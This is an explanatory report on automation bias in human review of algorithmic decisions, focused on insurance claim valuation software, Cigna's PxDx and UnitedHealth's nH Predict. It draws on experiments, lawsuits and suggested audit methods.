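Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation bias. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human. Under the second definition, there would be no automation bias even if 80 percent of participants had followed the score from each source, a rate that would alarm an auditor. In fact, nearly nine in ten of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants went against the low score, whether it came from the algorithm or the human. It is unclear whether they were right to do so, because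 the task had no correct answer and the researchers had described the scores as 95 percent accurate.

Whether people can see the contrary evidence seems to matter most. Skitka tested this in three further studies, in which 200 students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges in a plane, a car or a nuclear power plant. The researchers told them what each source indicated and how reliable it was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no general preference for the computer, and in the plane scenario they mostly chose the more reliable source.

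Skitka concluded that people in the flight task probably hadn't checked their gauges, rather than checking them and trusting the computer more. The Dutch participants also saw the written evaluation beside the score. Contrary evidence is harder for an adjuster to find. If the range is on her screen and the neurologist's letter is on page 60 of the medical records, she has to find the letter before she can weigh it against the range.

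A preference for acting may also cause some commission errors. In these studies' car and power plant scenarios, students tended to favour whichever source recommended doing something, such as stopping the car. The wrong recommendations in the flight task also called for action, so some of the 65 percent may reflect this preference. It would not obviously make an adjuster accept a recommended range, since overriding the range is the more active choice.

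Workload may also affect how often people accept wrong advice, but the evidence is mixed. The students in the flight task had to control a joystick while they watched the gauges, whereas those in the scenario studies had nothing else to do, so the difference in workload could explain some of the apparent effect of visibility. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the rate of reversals at about 7 percent but made the resulting estimates less accurate. For an insurer, that could mean that adjusters wrongly accept the same number of ranges but the underpayments are larger. Goddard also planned to test time pressure, but too few doctors took part.

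A task and checking its answer can differ in difficulty, which makes the effect of difficulty easy to misread. Reading a gauge is simple, yet students followed aids that their gauges contradicted. Dijkstra's most compliant participants rated the cases as easier, possibly because they did little checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to corroborate independently, which fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about complicated checks. Goddard found that task difficulty influenced how often doctors changed their decisions, but she cites another experiment in which harder trials led people to inspect the data more closely.

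When people see the advice may also matter. The doctors and pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while students in the flight task saw the aid's message as events unfolded. But the lower reversal rates don't prove that deciding first protects people, because they include many cases in which wrong advice could do no harm.

Participants in some experiments may also accept wrong advice because they have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. Low motivation can't be the whole explanation, since pilots and radiologists also followed wrong advice on tasks close to their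 own work. Still, it makes online workers' rate of accepting wrong advice a poor estimate for adjusters, who have a professional stake in their decisions but also a caseload to clear.

Participants also differed in how long they had to get used to the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that earlier research came from fields such as aviation, where people routinely use reliable automation. They expect officials to defer more to public-sector algorithms after repeated good experiences with them. Their participants made a single decision using a score they had never seen before. The radiologists received ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. An adjuster may have settled hundreds of claims within plausible ranges before the software badly undervalues one.

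## What reviewers need to know to object

An adjuster who has settled hundreds of claims within plausible ranges will notice a badly wrong figure only if she knows something the software doesn't account for. She may know something about the field, such as what a medical finding means or what local juries award for lasting pain. She may know how the system works, meaning which facts its rules use and which they leave out. Or she may know the individual case from the file and the claimant. An adjuster can be strong in two of these areas and still find a wrong figure convincing.

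### One claim and three reasons to accept the wrong figure

The software recommends $8,000 to $10,000 for the whiplash claim, but the claim is worth $14,000. Suppose the neurologist's letter predicts several years of pain and mentions that the driver has a numb thumb and a weak grip.

An adjuster who hasn't read the letter may be an excellent judge of injuries, but she lacks knowledge of this case. She has seen the physical therapist's notes and mistakes the injury for an ordinary whiplash with some soreness left, for which she would pay about $9,000 with or without the software.

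Another adjuster reads the letter but doesn't know the field. Numbness in the thumb can mean that the injury has affected a nerve in the neck as well as the muscles, but she reads it as another minor complaint. She also doesn't know what several years of pain are worth in that county, so the recommended range looks fair because she has nothing to compare it with.

A more knowledgeable colleague understands the letter but assumes the software has already allowed for it, because she entered "symptoms continue" as the prognosis. But the rule in this example gives 40 points to any moderate injury with continuing symptoms, whether the doctor expects them to last two more months or ten more years. She accepts the range because she doesn't know how crude the rule is.

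An auditor can find out which kind of knowledge each adjuster lacks by asking her what is in the letter, what she would pay if the software didn't exist, and how the range would change if the doctor had predicted two months of pain. The correct answer to the last question is that it wouldn't change.

The training that Romano and Hunter describe mostly teaches adjusters to operate Colossus. Organising the medical records for data entry should improve their knowledge of the case, but it won't show them where the rules are wrong. Some adjusters learn part of this by running the same claim repeatedly with different answers, a habit that ISO thought called for "further training". An insurer has reason to worry about adjusters who do this to get a higher number, but it is also one of the few ways they can discover what the software ignores.

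### Immigration decisions with visible rules

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant experiment on knowledge of a system's rules. Participants decided whether to grant asylum requests and residence permits in 30 cases modelled on the work of the Dutch immigration service. Every case had an undisputed correct answer, and all participants received the relevant legislation beforehand.

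Participants made decisions under three conditions. In one, they had no software. In another, a machine-learning system suggested a decision and showed its confidence level. In the third, a rule-based system suggested a decision, and participants could look at the rules and input data behind it. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong, and nobody told the participants how often to expect a mistake.

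| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No software | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Other participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| All participants | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

These participants often overrode the system. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have made 15 correct decisions. With visible rules, participants averaged 25.8, so even if they accepted all 15 correct suggestions, they must have rejected an average of at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong ones, or 72 percent. In Dijkstra's experiment, by contrast, half the participants agreed with the wrong advice every time.

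It is odd that the software helped at all, because when there are only two possible answers, a suggestion that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. The display may have helped more than the suggestion did, since the rules pointed participants to the relevant facts and the input data let them spot a wrong entry. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also rose with machine learning, which came without rules. A suggestion that contradicts someone's first impression may make them look again. The suggestions may also have been right mainly in the hard cases, where people needed help, and wrong in the easy ones, where they could see the mistake. Janssen and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

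For the same reason, the experiment is weaker evidence for visible rules than its averages suggest. Participants got about one more case in 30 right with rules than with machine learning, and the two systems differed in more than transparency. The certainty figure may itself have done some harm. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, people reviewed automated diagnoses of a network's performance. When the system's stated confidence was higher, they examined less information and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Colossus shows no certainty figure, but an adjuster might read a narrow range as a sign of precision, even though the bottom is usually set 20 percent below the top, however unusual the injury.

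The researchers also counted participants as "experienced" if they had once applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit themselves. Most participants were master's students on courses that prepare people for government work, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough immigration officials. People who have applied know something about the field, but much less than a caseworker does.

Even so, experienced participants did better in every condition. Their lead was largest without software, at 4.0 cases, compared with 2.9 with visible rules, and a statistical test gave no evidence that the effect of experience differed between conditions. Janssen and colleagues concluded that experience helped people detect the software's mistakes, but the experienced participants seem to have been better at immigration decisions generally.

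Participants needed different knowledge to catch different types of planted mistakes. Some mistakes came from wrong input data, which a participant could catch by reading the case closely. Others came from a rule that didn't suit the circumstances or from an exception that no rule covered. A breakdown by type of mistake would have shown whether seeing the rules helped with all of these or mainly with the wrong data. An insurer could get that breakdown from its own planted mistakes.

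### How much of the system a reviewer has to understand

Few adjusters will study 600 injury codes, and they may not need to. Lehner and colleagues cite a study by Lehner and Zirk (1987), which found that even a "rudimentary understanding" of how an expert system works could improve users' performance dramatically. For claims software, that might mean knowing three things an adjuster could learn in an afternoon: the prognosis code has a large effect, the doctor's narrative has none unless someone translates it into a code, and the insurer sets the price of a point.

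An adjuster would have trouble learning from the software when its advice is likely to be wrong. Lehner and colleagues observed that few decision aids are designed to help users recognise such cases, and that developers who want an organisation to adopt their product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses. Colossus's owners have even treated its workings as trade secrets.

Showing the rule behind a single answer may not be enough either. *Evaluating XAI* compared ways of explaining a system's advice. According to notes on the study, rule-based explanations helped people identify the fact that decided a case but did not teach them to predict what the system would do. An adjuster could see that "symptoms continue" produced the 40 points and still not realise that ten years of symptoms would produce the same 40. To object, she needs to know what the rule would produce with different facts.

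### When experienced people reject good advice

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found that more experience didn't always make people better at using advice. Their experiment involved 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Each worker got technical problems to solve by hand and, in most cases, the same problems to solve again with a new machine-learning tool. The tool searched about 7,000 sets of instructions, listed the likely solutions and carried out whichever one the worker chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90 percent of the time, though nobody told the workers this.

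Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it. Those with ten or more years did about as well either way, and those with three years or less did worse with the tool. Both of these groups often declined to use correct suggestions.

Their reasons seem to have differed. The beginners said they couldn't judge whether a suggestion was right and thought it would be easier to solve the problem by hand than to repair the damage from a wrong solution. They tended to turn down the problems that took longer to solve. The most experienced workers turned down problems that were no harder than the ones they attempted. They trusted their own understanding of the company's systems and felt responsible for anything that went wrong, such as an important server going down. When they attempted a problem with the tool, they were more likely than the beginners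 to solve it.

This last comparison is exploratory, because people chose which problems to attempt. The veterans' caution also looks more reasonable than it would from the 90 percent figure alone, because they saw only a short label for each solution, not the steps, and couldn't know the tool's record. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience. An auditor would probably want adjusters to be as cautious about an unexplained settlement range.

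Other experiments show more clearly that experts can do worse when they rely on their own judgement. Allen and Choudhury describe a 1986 study by Arkes and co-authors in which people who knew a lot about baseball used a helpful decision rule less than people who knew less, and made worse judgements as a result. In a 2019 study by Logg and co-authors, national security professionals gave little weight to forecasting advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They discounted advice from both algorithms and people, so their resistance was not specific to algorithms.

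An experienced adjuster with the same habit could look like a conscientious reviewer while rejecting many fair ranges.

Feeling knowledgeable may affect people differently from being knowledgeable. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game of repeated choices with an optional computer adviser. Players who said they were more familiar with this kind of game reported more trust in the adviser but followed it less. A survey that asks adjusters whether they trust the software could therefore be a poor measure of how often they follow its recommendations.

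The results from the game are also a reason for caution about explanations. Explanations persuaded only players who reported very little familiarity, yet Schaffer and colleagues found that showing them to more familiar players led to automation bias, by which they meant over-trusting the technology. People in the immigration experiment made better decisions when they could see the rules, but an explanation can also reassure someone who would otherwise have kept checking.

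### The claim that insurers hired less experienced adjusters

If beginners struggle to judge advice, it matters whether claims software has led insurers to put more of them in charge of claims. The assertion that it has comes from a sentence in Romano and Hunter's introduction, where they write that insurers have "been able to hire less-experienced employees".

Romano was in a good position to know, since he had more than 28 years' experience in claims and his duties at Allstate included training employees to use Colossus. The claim also fits a common purpose of expert systems. *What Is An Expert System?*, a guide for the petroleum industry, says such a program would let a technician do complex analyses that previously required a human expert.

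But the sentence has no footnote, although the report documents many of its other claims with court records. Romano and Hunter don't compare adjusters' experience, pay or training before and after an insurer installed the software, and they don't name the insurers that changed their hiring. "Able to hire" is a weaker claim than "hired". The sales material they quote advertises lower claim payments, not cheaper staff, and ISO wrote that using Colossus brought a "significant additional administrative cost". The claim is plausible testimony from an informed critic, but it doesn't show how common the practice was or how much experience insurers gave up.

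Personnel records could show whether insurers hired less experienced adjusters after installing the software. A regulator could compare the claims experience of new hires before and after installation, and do the same over the same period for insurers that didn't install it, since companies may have cut experienced staff for other reasons. The regulator would still need to test whether the less experienced adjusters missed more of the software's wrong ranges.

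Inexperience does not always lead to deference. The newest IT workers avoided a tool they couldn't judge. In *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system*, players of a business game could choose whether to consult an advice program, and the "worst" potential users were particularly reluctant to do so. Both groups could work without the software. An adjuster whose employer requires a Colossus valuation for every injury claim doesn't have that option, and if she can't value the claim herself, the recommended range is the only figure she has.

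### How the skill of valuing claims can fade

Even an insurer that keeps its experienced adjusters may lose some of what they know. An adjuster who values claims unaided reads the file, decides on a figure and negotiates with the claimant's lawyer. If the lawyer rejects $9,000 and a jury later awards $14,000, she learns something about that type of injury. Over several hundred claims, she builds a sense of what injuries are worth and uses it whenever a new figure looks odd.

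Adjusters who use claims software no longer have to value injuries themselves. Veterans get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn how. Both still read medical records, so their knowledge of individual cases could survive or even improve as their ability to value an injury declines. They might easily catch a wrong prognosis code but not know that the insurer had set the value of a point too low.

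The IT experiment provides some evidence that people don't learn a task by watching a computer do it. Workers who had solved a problem with the tool did not find the same problem easier to solve by hand afterwards. According to Allen and Choudhury, the tool didn't display the steps it followed, so there was little to learn from. Colossus similarly gives an adjuster a range without teaching her how to value the injury. But the sessions lasted only four hours, so they can't show what happens to adjusters over years. They also show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

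An insurer could measure whether its adjusters' skill is fading by having the same adjusters value closed claims blind every year. A single comparison of older and newer staff would not show this. The insurer has its own reason to find out, because it relied on experienced adjusters to set Colossus's first values. If it held another benchmark session today, adjusters who had spent their careers with the software might repeat the values they had learned from it.

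## How targets, approvals and time limits discourage overrides

An adjuster who has kept her skill may read the neurologist's letter, value the whiplash claim at $14,000, see that the software's range stops at $10,000, and still offer $9,000. She has found the error and knows how to correct it, but correcting it would take time and cause her trouble, while the driver would get the benefit.

Nobody asks an adjuster to explain an offer inside the software's range. To exceed it, she has to write down why the software is wrong and, at some insurers, get a supervisor's approval while her other claims wait. If she turns out to have overpaid, her signed reasons are in the file.

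### How sure a reviewer has to be

These costs raise what Woods called the response criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before rejecting a solution. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose the blame for accepting a bad range costs the adjuster 3 units of trouble, the blame for overriding a good one costs her 10, and the paperwork for any override costs her 2. If she thinks the probability that the range is wrong is *p*, accepting it costs her 3*p* on average, and overriding it costs 2 + 10(1 − *p*). Overriding is the cheaper choice for her only if:

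3*p* > 2 + 10(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 12/13, so she has to be about 92 percent sure.

| Blame for a wrong override | Paperwork | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the same as for accepting a bad range | None | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 83% |
| 10 | None | 77% |
| 10 | 2 | 92% |

An adjuster who is 80 percent sure the range is wrong would override it if there were no paperwork, even with the heavier blame. If she has to write a case and wait for approval, she accepts the range, even if the blame is equal. If accepting a bad range carries no blame at all, she never overrides, however sure she is. Real adjusters don't do this calculation, and many presumably care whether the driver gets a fair payment, which gives them another reason not to accept a bad range.

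An auditor can easily verify the paperwork by reading the rules and looking at the screens. The evidence on blame is weaker, consisting mostly of Woods's reasoning and remarks such as those of the veteran IT workers who felt responsible if a server went down. But some mistakes in injury claims are more visible than others. A payment above the range shows up in the insurer's reports, while a driver who settles for too little may never find out.

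### Pay and approval rules in claims departments

Documents from the *Hensley* lawsuit give limited evidence of how insurers supervised adjusters who used Colossus. Romano and Hunter quote notes by a representative of the insurer Westfield on what people from other insurers said at a meeting of Colossus users. They also quote a second set of Westfield notes, apparently from phone calls and a visit, in which two conversations are dated August 1999. The evidence is therefore a consumer group's selection from one insurer's notes about other companies, and at least some of it is 27 years old.

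According to the meeting notes, an Ohio Casualty representative said everything went through a "Colossus supervisor" before negotiation and that the company had "Colossus goals tied to compensation". The notes don't include details of the goals, but the words "error dates" follow in brackets. If the writer meant "error rates", the company may have been rewarding accurate data entry instead of low payments.

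A check before negotiation could help claimants if the supervisor compares the codes with the medical records. But the supervisor also approves a figure before the claimant's lawyer has said anything. If the lawyer then sends the neurologist's letter, the adjuster has to ask her supervisor to revise a figure he has already approved.

Insurers differed in how strictly they held adjusters to Colossus's range. Some required adjusters to use Colossus on every qualifying claim and stay within its range, an approach described in the notes as the "hammer". Ohio Casualty did this for claims of up to $100,000, except those it settled on the first call, and only a manager could waive use of the program. At Motorists Mutual, adjusters could pay more than the maximum if a supervisor agreed, and the company's claims consultant thought the hammer was the wrong way to introduce the software. St. Paul left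 the decision to adjusters, although its reports could show whether they were "in compliance".

Supervisors also received figures that made overrides look bad. State Auto sent them a monthly report on savings. Grange measured compliance internally and, according to the notes, judged the results ineffective if the amounts it paid did not trend downward. An adjuster who overrode a range because it was too low would have made those figures worse, even if she was right.

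An Allstate memo from the same lawsuit shows that formal permission may not lead to many overrides. It allowed adjusters to pay more than the Colossus maximum, within their own settlement authority. But it also told managers that the goal was for an adjuster's average settlement to equal the amount set in the evaluation process, and that adjusters would want to stay within or below the range in most cases. The memo doesn't give the adjusters' reasons, but they may have thought the ranges were fair or noticed that their managers were comparing their averages.

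An insurer without any software would still limit how much a junior adjuster can pay, and requiring a signature for every payment above $25,000 is a control on large payments. An approval rule controls disagreement with the software when a $10,500 payment needs a signature because the recommended range stops at $10,000, while a $20,000 payment on another claim doesn't because it falls within its range. An adjuster can also avoid this second kind of rule by choosing a more serious injury code, which raises the range.

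### Cigna's bulk denials

Internal records obtained by journalists and lawsuits filed by patients provide more recent examples from two American health insurers. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

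PxDx is rule-based. Cigna's staff listed tests and procedures and the illnesses that justified each one. If the procedure on a claim doesn't match a diagnosis on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors met this requirement by signing denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one of them said that it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

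Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the same period. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

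The savings depended on doctors not opening the files. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Bulk sign-off removed that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had previously paid every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Having a doctor open each file to look for exceptions could easily have cost more than that.

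Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind PxDx, defended it by saying that it identified unnecessary or even harmful care, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" that required many more doctors. This argument is reasonable if the system's list is almost always right. But Cigna would have needed to know how often the list was wrong, and it could learn little about that from appeals because, by its own estimate, only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

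Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was the way to document one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. His case shows that the list could be wrong and that a doctor who did look at the case could repeat the mistake, but it doesn't show how often either happened.

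Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that no patient is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. Cigna later said that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, that other insurers and the federal Medicare agency use similar reviews, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Its list of permitted pairs still works as a set of if-then rules, though it is much simpler than a machine-learning model. ProPublica found that the federal system blocks wrongly coded claims but, unlike PxDx, doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds.

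Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors controlled PxDx and so made the decisions, as its health plans required. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Drozd refused to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he made no finding on how the doctors had actually worked. He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over PxDx, because they had no evidence to counter Cigna's statement that it hadn't used the system to deny their claims.

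The case has not reached trial. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were being questioned jointly by lawyers from this case and from a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

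Cigna also timed decisions that its doctors made outside PxDx. An article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. In the article, Day recalled that medical directors wrote to say they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job".

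Under a time target, a doctor who overrides a recommendation has less time for her other cases. Suppose she needs four minutes to accept a recommendation and 24 to read the file thoroughly and write an argument against it. If she overrides one recommendation in ten, her average rises to six minutes per case. To bring it back to four, she would have to finish the other nine cases in less than two minutes each, and she might then miss errors in those.

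### nH Predict and the length of a stay

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth centres on nH Predict, software that makes statistical predictions instead of applying written rules. It compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and later renamed, uses the software to help manage care for members of Medicare Advantage plans.

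Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, relays reporting by the health news outlet STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. The documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry and the account is secondhand, but a court could check a target this specific.

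One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. Even then, it would leave little room to disagree with the projections. If ten patients each have a projected stay of 20 days, the total is 200 days and the target allows up to 202. If one patient needs ten extra days, the other nine stays have to be a combined eight days shorter than projected.

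UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which care coordinators may approve further care but may not refuse it. Judging by its examples, the coordinators are mostly nurses and therapists. A coordinator who can't establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. It says staff use the prediction to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

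On this account, the approval rules favour the patient, because a coordinator can extend a stay by herself but needs a doctor to end coverage. A target for the length of stay would discourage her from granting extensions, since each one could take her further from the target.

The two accounts could both be partly true. UnitedHealth says that coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, although they choose the final date themselves. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage about then, while one reviewed on day 25 will probably keep it for another week. The prediction could therefore affect how long patients stay even if no doctor looked at it.

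The family of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, says that UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm. Lokken was 91, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals, which many people now repeat as a 90 percent error rate. But it says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

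In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. It let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its own contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. These documents could show whether the 1 percent target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage, and it did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code.

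The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. It adopted both at once, so the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and policies as well as from its software.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had waited too long. Motions to certify a class were still to come. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

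### Workload and the speed of agreement

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider studied decisions in customer-facing services with roughly 400 participants. They found that workers were averse to using algorithmic recommendations to make fast decisions, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* How quickly people adopted a suggestion depended on how much they trusted its accuracy and on the pressure of work.

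Some reviewers would apparently like to think longer than their employer allows, so laziness may not fully explain why they defer. Keppler says managers should decide whether they want an algorithm to make workers faster or more accurate. An insurer that sets a four-minute target has in effect chosen speed, regardless of its policy on human review.

A reviewer can hesitate for ten minutes and then accept the recommendation, so an auditor can't treat a long handling time as proof that the reviewer felt free to reject it.

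### Adjusters who dislike their tools

Claims adjusters complained about AI more than workers in any other occupation in a 2026 analysis by the job-review site Glassdoor. TechSpot reports that 98 percent of adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative. Many adjusters said that managers were pushing tools that didn't work well and made it harder to serve policyholders. This low opinion of the software makes it surprising that adjusters rarely override its recommendations.

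But the 98 percent is a share of the reviews that mentioned AI, not of all adjusters, and people satisfied with a tool may not think to mention it. The complaints TechSpot describes are mostly about newer tools that take the first report of a loss, sort claims or summarise documents, which differ from rule-based valuation programs such as Colossus.

People can also dislike a tool and still follow it, as the Polish job-centre clerks did. Ahmad Jackson, a former claims employee at a large insurer, said that its AI often misclassified new claims and that adjusters had to transfer the files and deal with faulty summaries. They corrected these errors because a misrouted claim creates work until someone moves it, whereas a settlement range that is $4,000 too low creates no extra work unless the claimant objects.

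Jackson left for another insurer, which may be getting harder to do. Employment in the sector fell by 21 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor found that entry-level postings had halved since 2025. An adjuster who fears for her job has another reason to avoid arguing with her supervisor. Yet even if she accepts the software's output, TechSpot notes that customers may blame her for its mistakes.

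### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor can start with the time stamps on each case. She should look at the whole distribution, because an average of four minutes could mean that the reviewer worked carefully on every file, or that she spent eight minutes on half of them and a few seconds on the rest. Fifty approvals with the same time stamp were made as a batch. A reviewer may approve a case quickly without deferring to the system if she read the records the day before, so the auditor also needs to know whether and when the reviewer opened them.

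Counting overrides separately for each supervisor's team can show whether management affects how often adjusters override the system. Suppose two teams each handle 200 similar claims, and one overrides 4 while the other overrides 18. The auditor should count how many overrides each team requested. If the first team requested 18 and its supervisor refused 14, his refusals are the immediate reason for the low rate. If it requested only 4 and he approved them all, the adjusters may have stopped asking, or they may not have noticed the errors. Romano and Hunter also advise checking whether anyone told an adjuster to change her original entries in a way that lowered the range.

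A bonus for low average payments or for "compliance" may have the same effect as a bonus for staying in the software's range, even if no one mentions the software. The auditor should also read the pay and review criteria for supervisors and managers, since Allstate's 2010 settlement with regulators banned such incentives for adjusters but not for their superiors. Romano says his salary at Allstate depended partly on the average cost of claims.

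The auditor can also process the same case twice on a test system, accepting the recommendation once and overriding it once, and count the fields, written reasons and signatures each choice requires. Asking for reasons is sensible, but requiring them only for overrides, as the Spanish police reportedly do with VioGén, makes agreeing easier even when the recommendation is wrong.

An auditor can show how much targets, approvals and time limits matter by asking adjusters to assess 100 closed claims anonymously, with the system's original ranges visible and no consequences for their answers. If they mark 15 of the ranges as too low, but the same office exceeded the range in only 2 of every 100 similar live claims, failure to notice errors can't explain most of the gap.

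## Changes that make review work

If adjusters recognise wrong ranges in an anonymous exercise but accept them on live claims, their manager should start with the targets and approval rules, because a redesigned screen won't help people who already know the range is wrong. It may help adjusters who haven't noticed the error, and most experiments on improving review involve people in that situation.

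### Valuing the claim before seeing the range

An adjuster who must write down a value before the software shows its range has to form her own view. If she writes $14,000 and the software's range stops at $10,000, the disagreement stays on record even if she later accepts that range.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people in Spain. They read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the witness statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the system's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the system's rating.

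In the case with the wrong rating, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged after. But once the first group had seen the rating and confirmed or changed their answers, only 43.2 percent were right. The other group scored 34.2 percent at that step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating outright, while 67 ended up at "medium". An adjuster might similarly compromise by moving from $14,000 to $11,500.

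A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Participants who judged first were initially more accurate on the three cases with wrong advice, but after seeing the advice, 31.3 percent of them were right on all three, compared with 29.5 percent of the other group. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, then moved them on average about halfway towards the AI system's advice.

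Judging first therefore protected the recorded judgement much better than it protected the final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first, the system give a second opinion, and a third party settle disagreements. In a claims office, a second adjuster could settle them whenever the first adjuster's value is far from the range.

Professionals who judge first may also ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's results from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree, those who diagnosed first were right slightly more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 percent) and slightly less often when it was right (94 against 96 percent). The group that diagnosed first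 changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings. Across all findings, the AI alone was more accurate than either group, so ignoring it reduced accuracy.

Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, but individual speeds varied so much that a study of 19 people could easily have missed a difference. Radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for the others.

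*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three designs that delay an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the other three designs. But people using those three designs still found the right ingredient only 27 percent of the time on these questions, while people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time.

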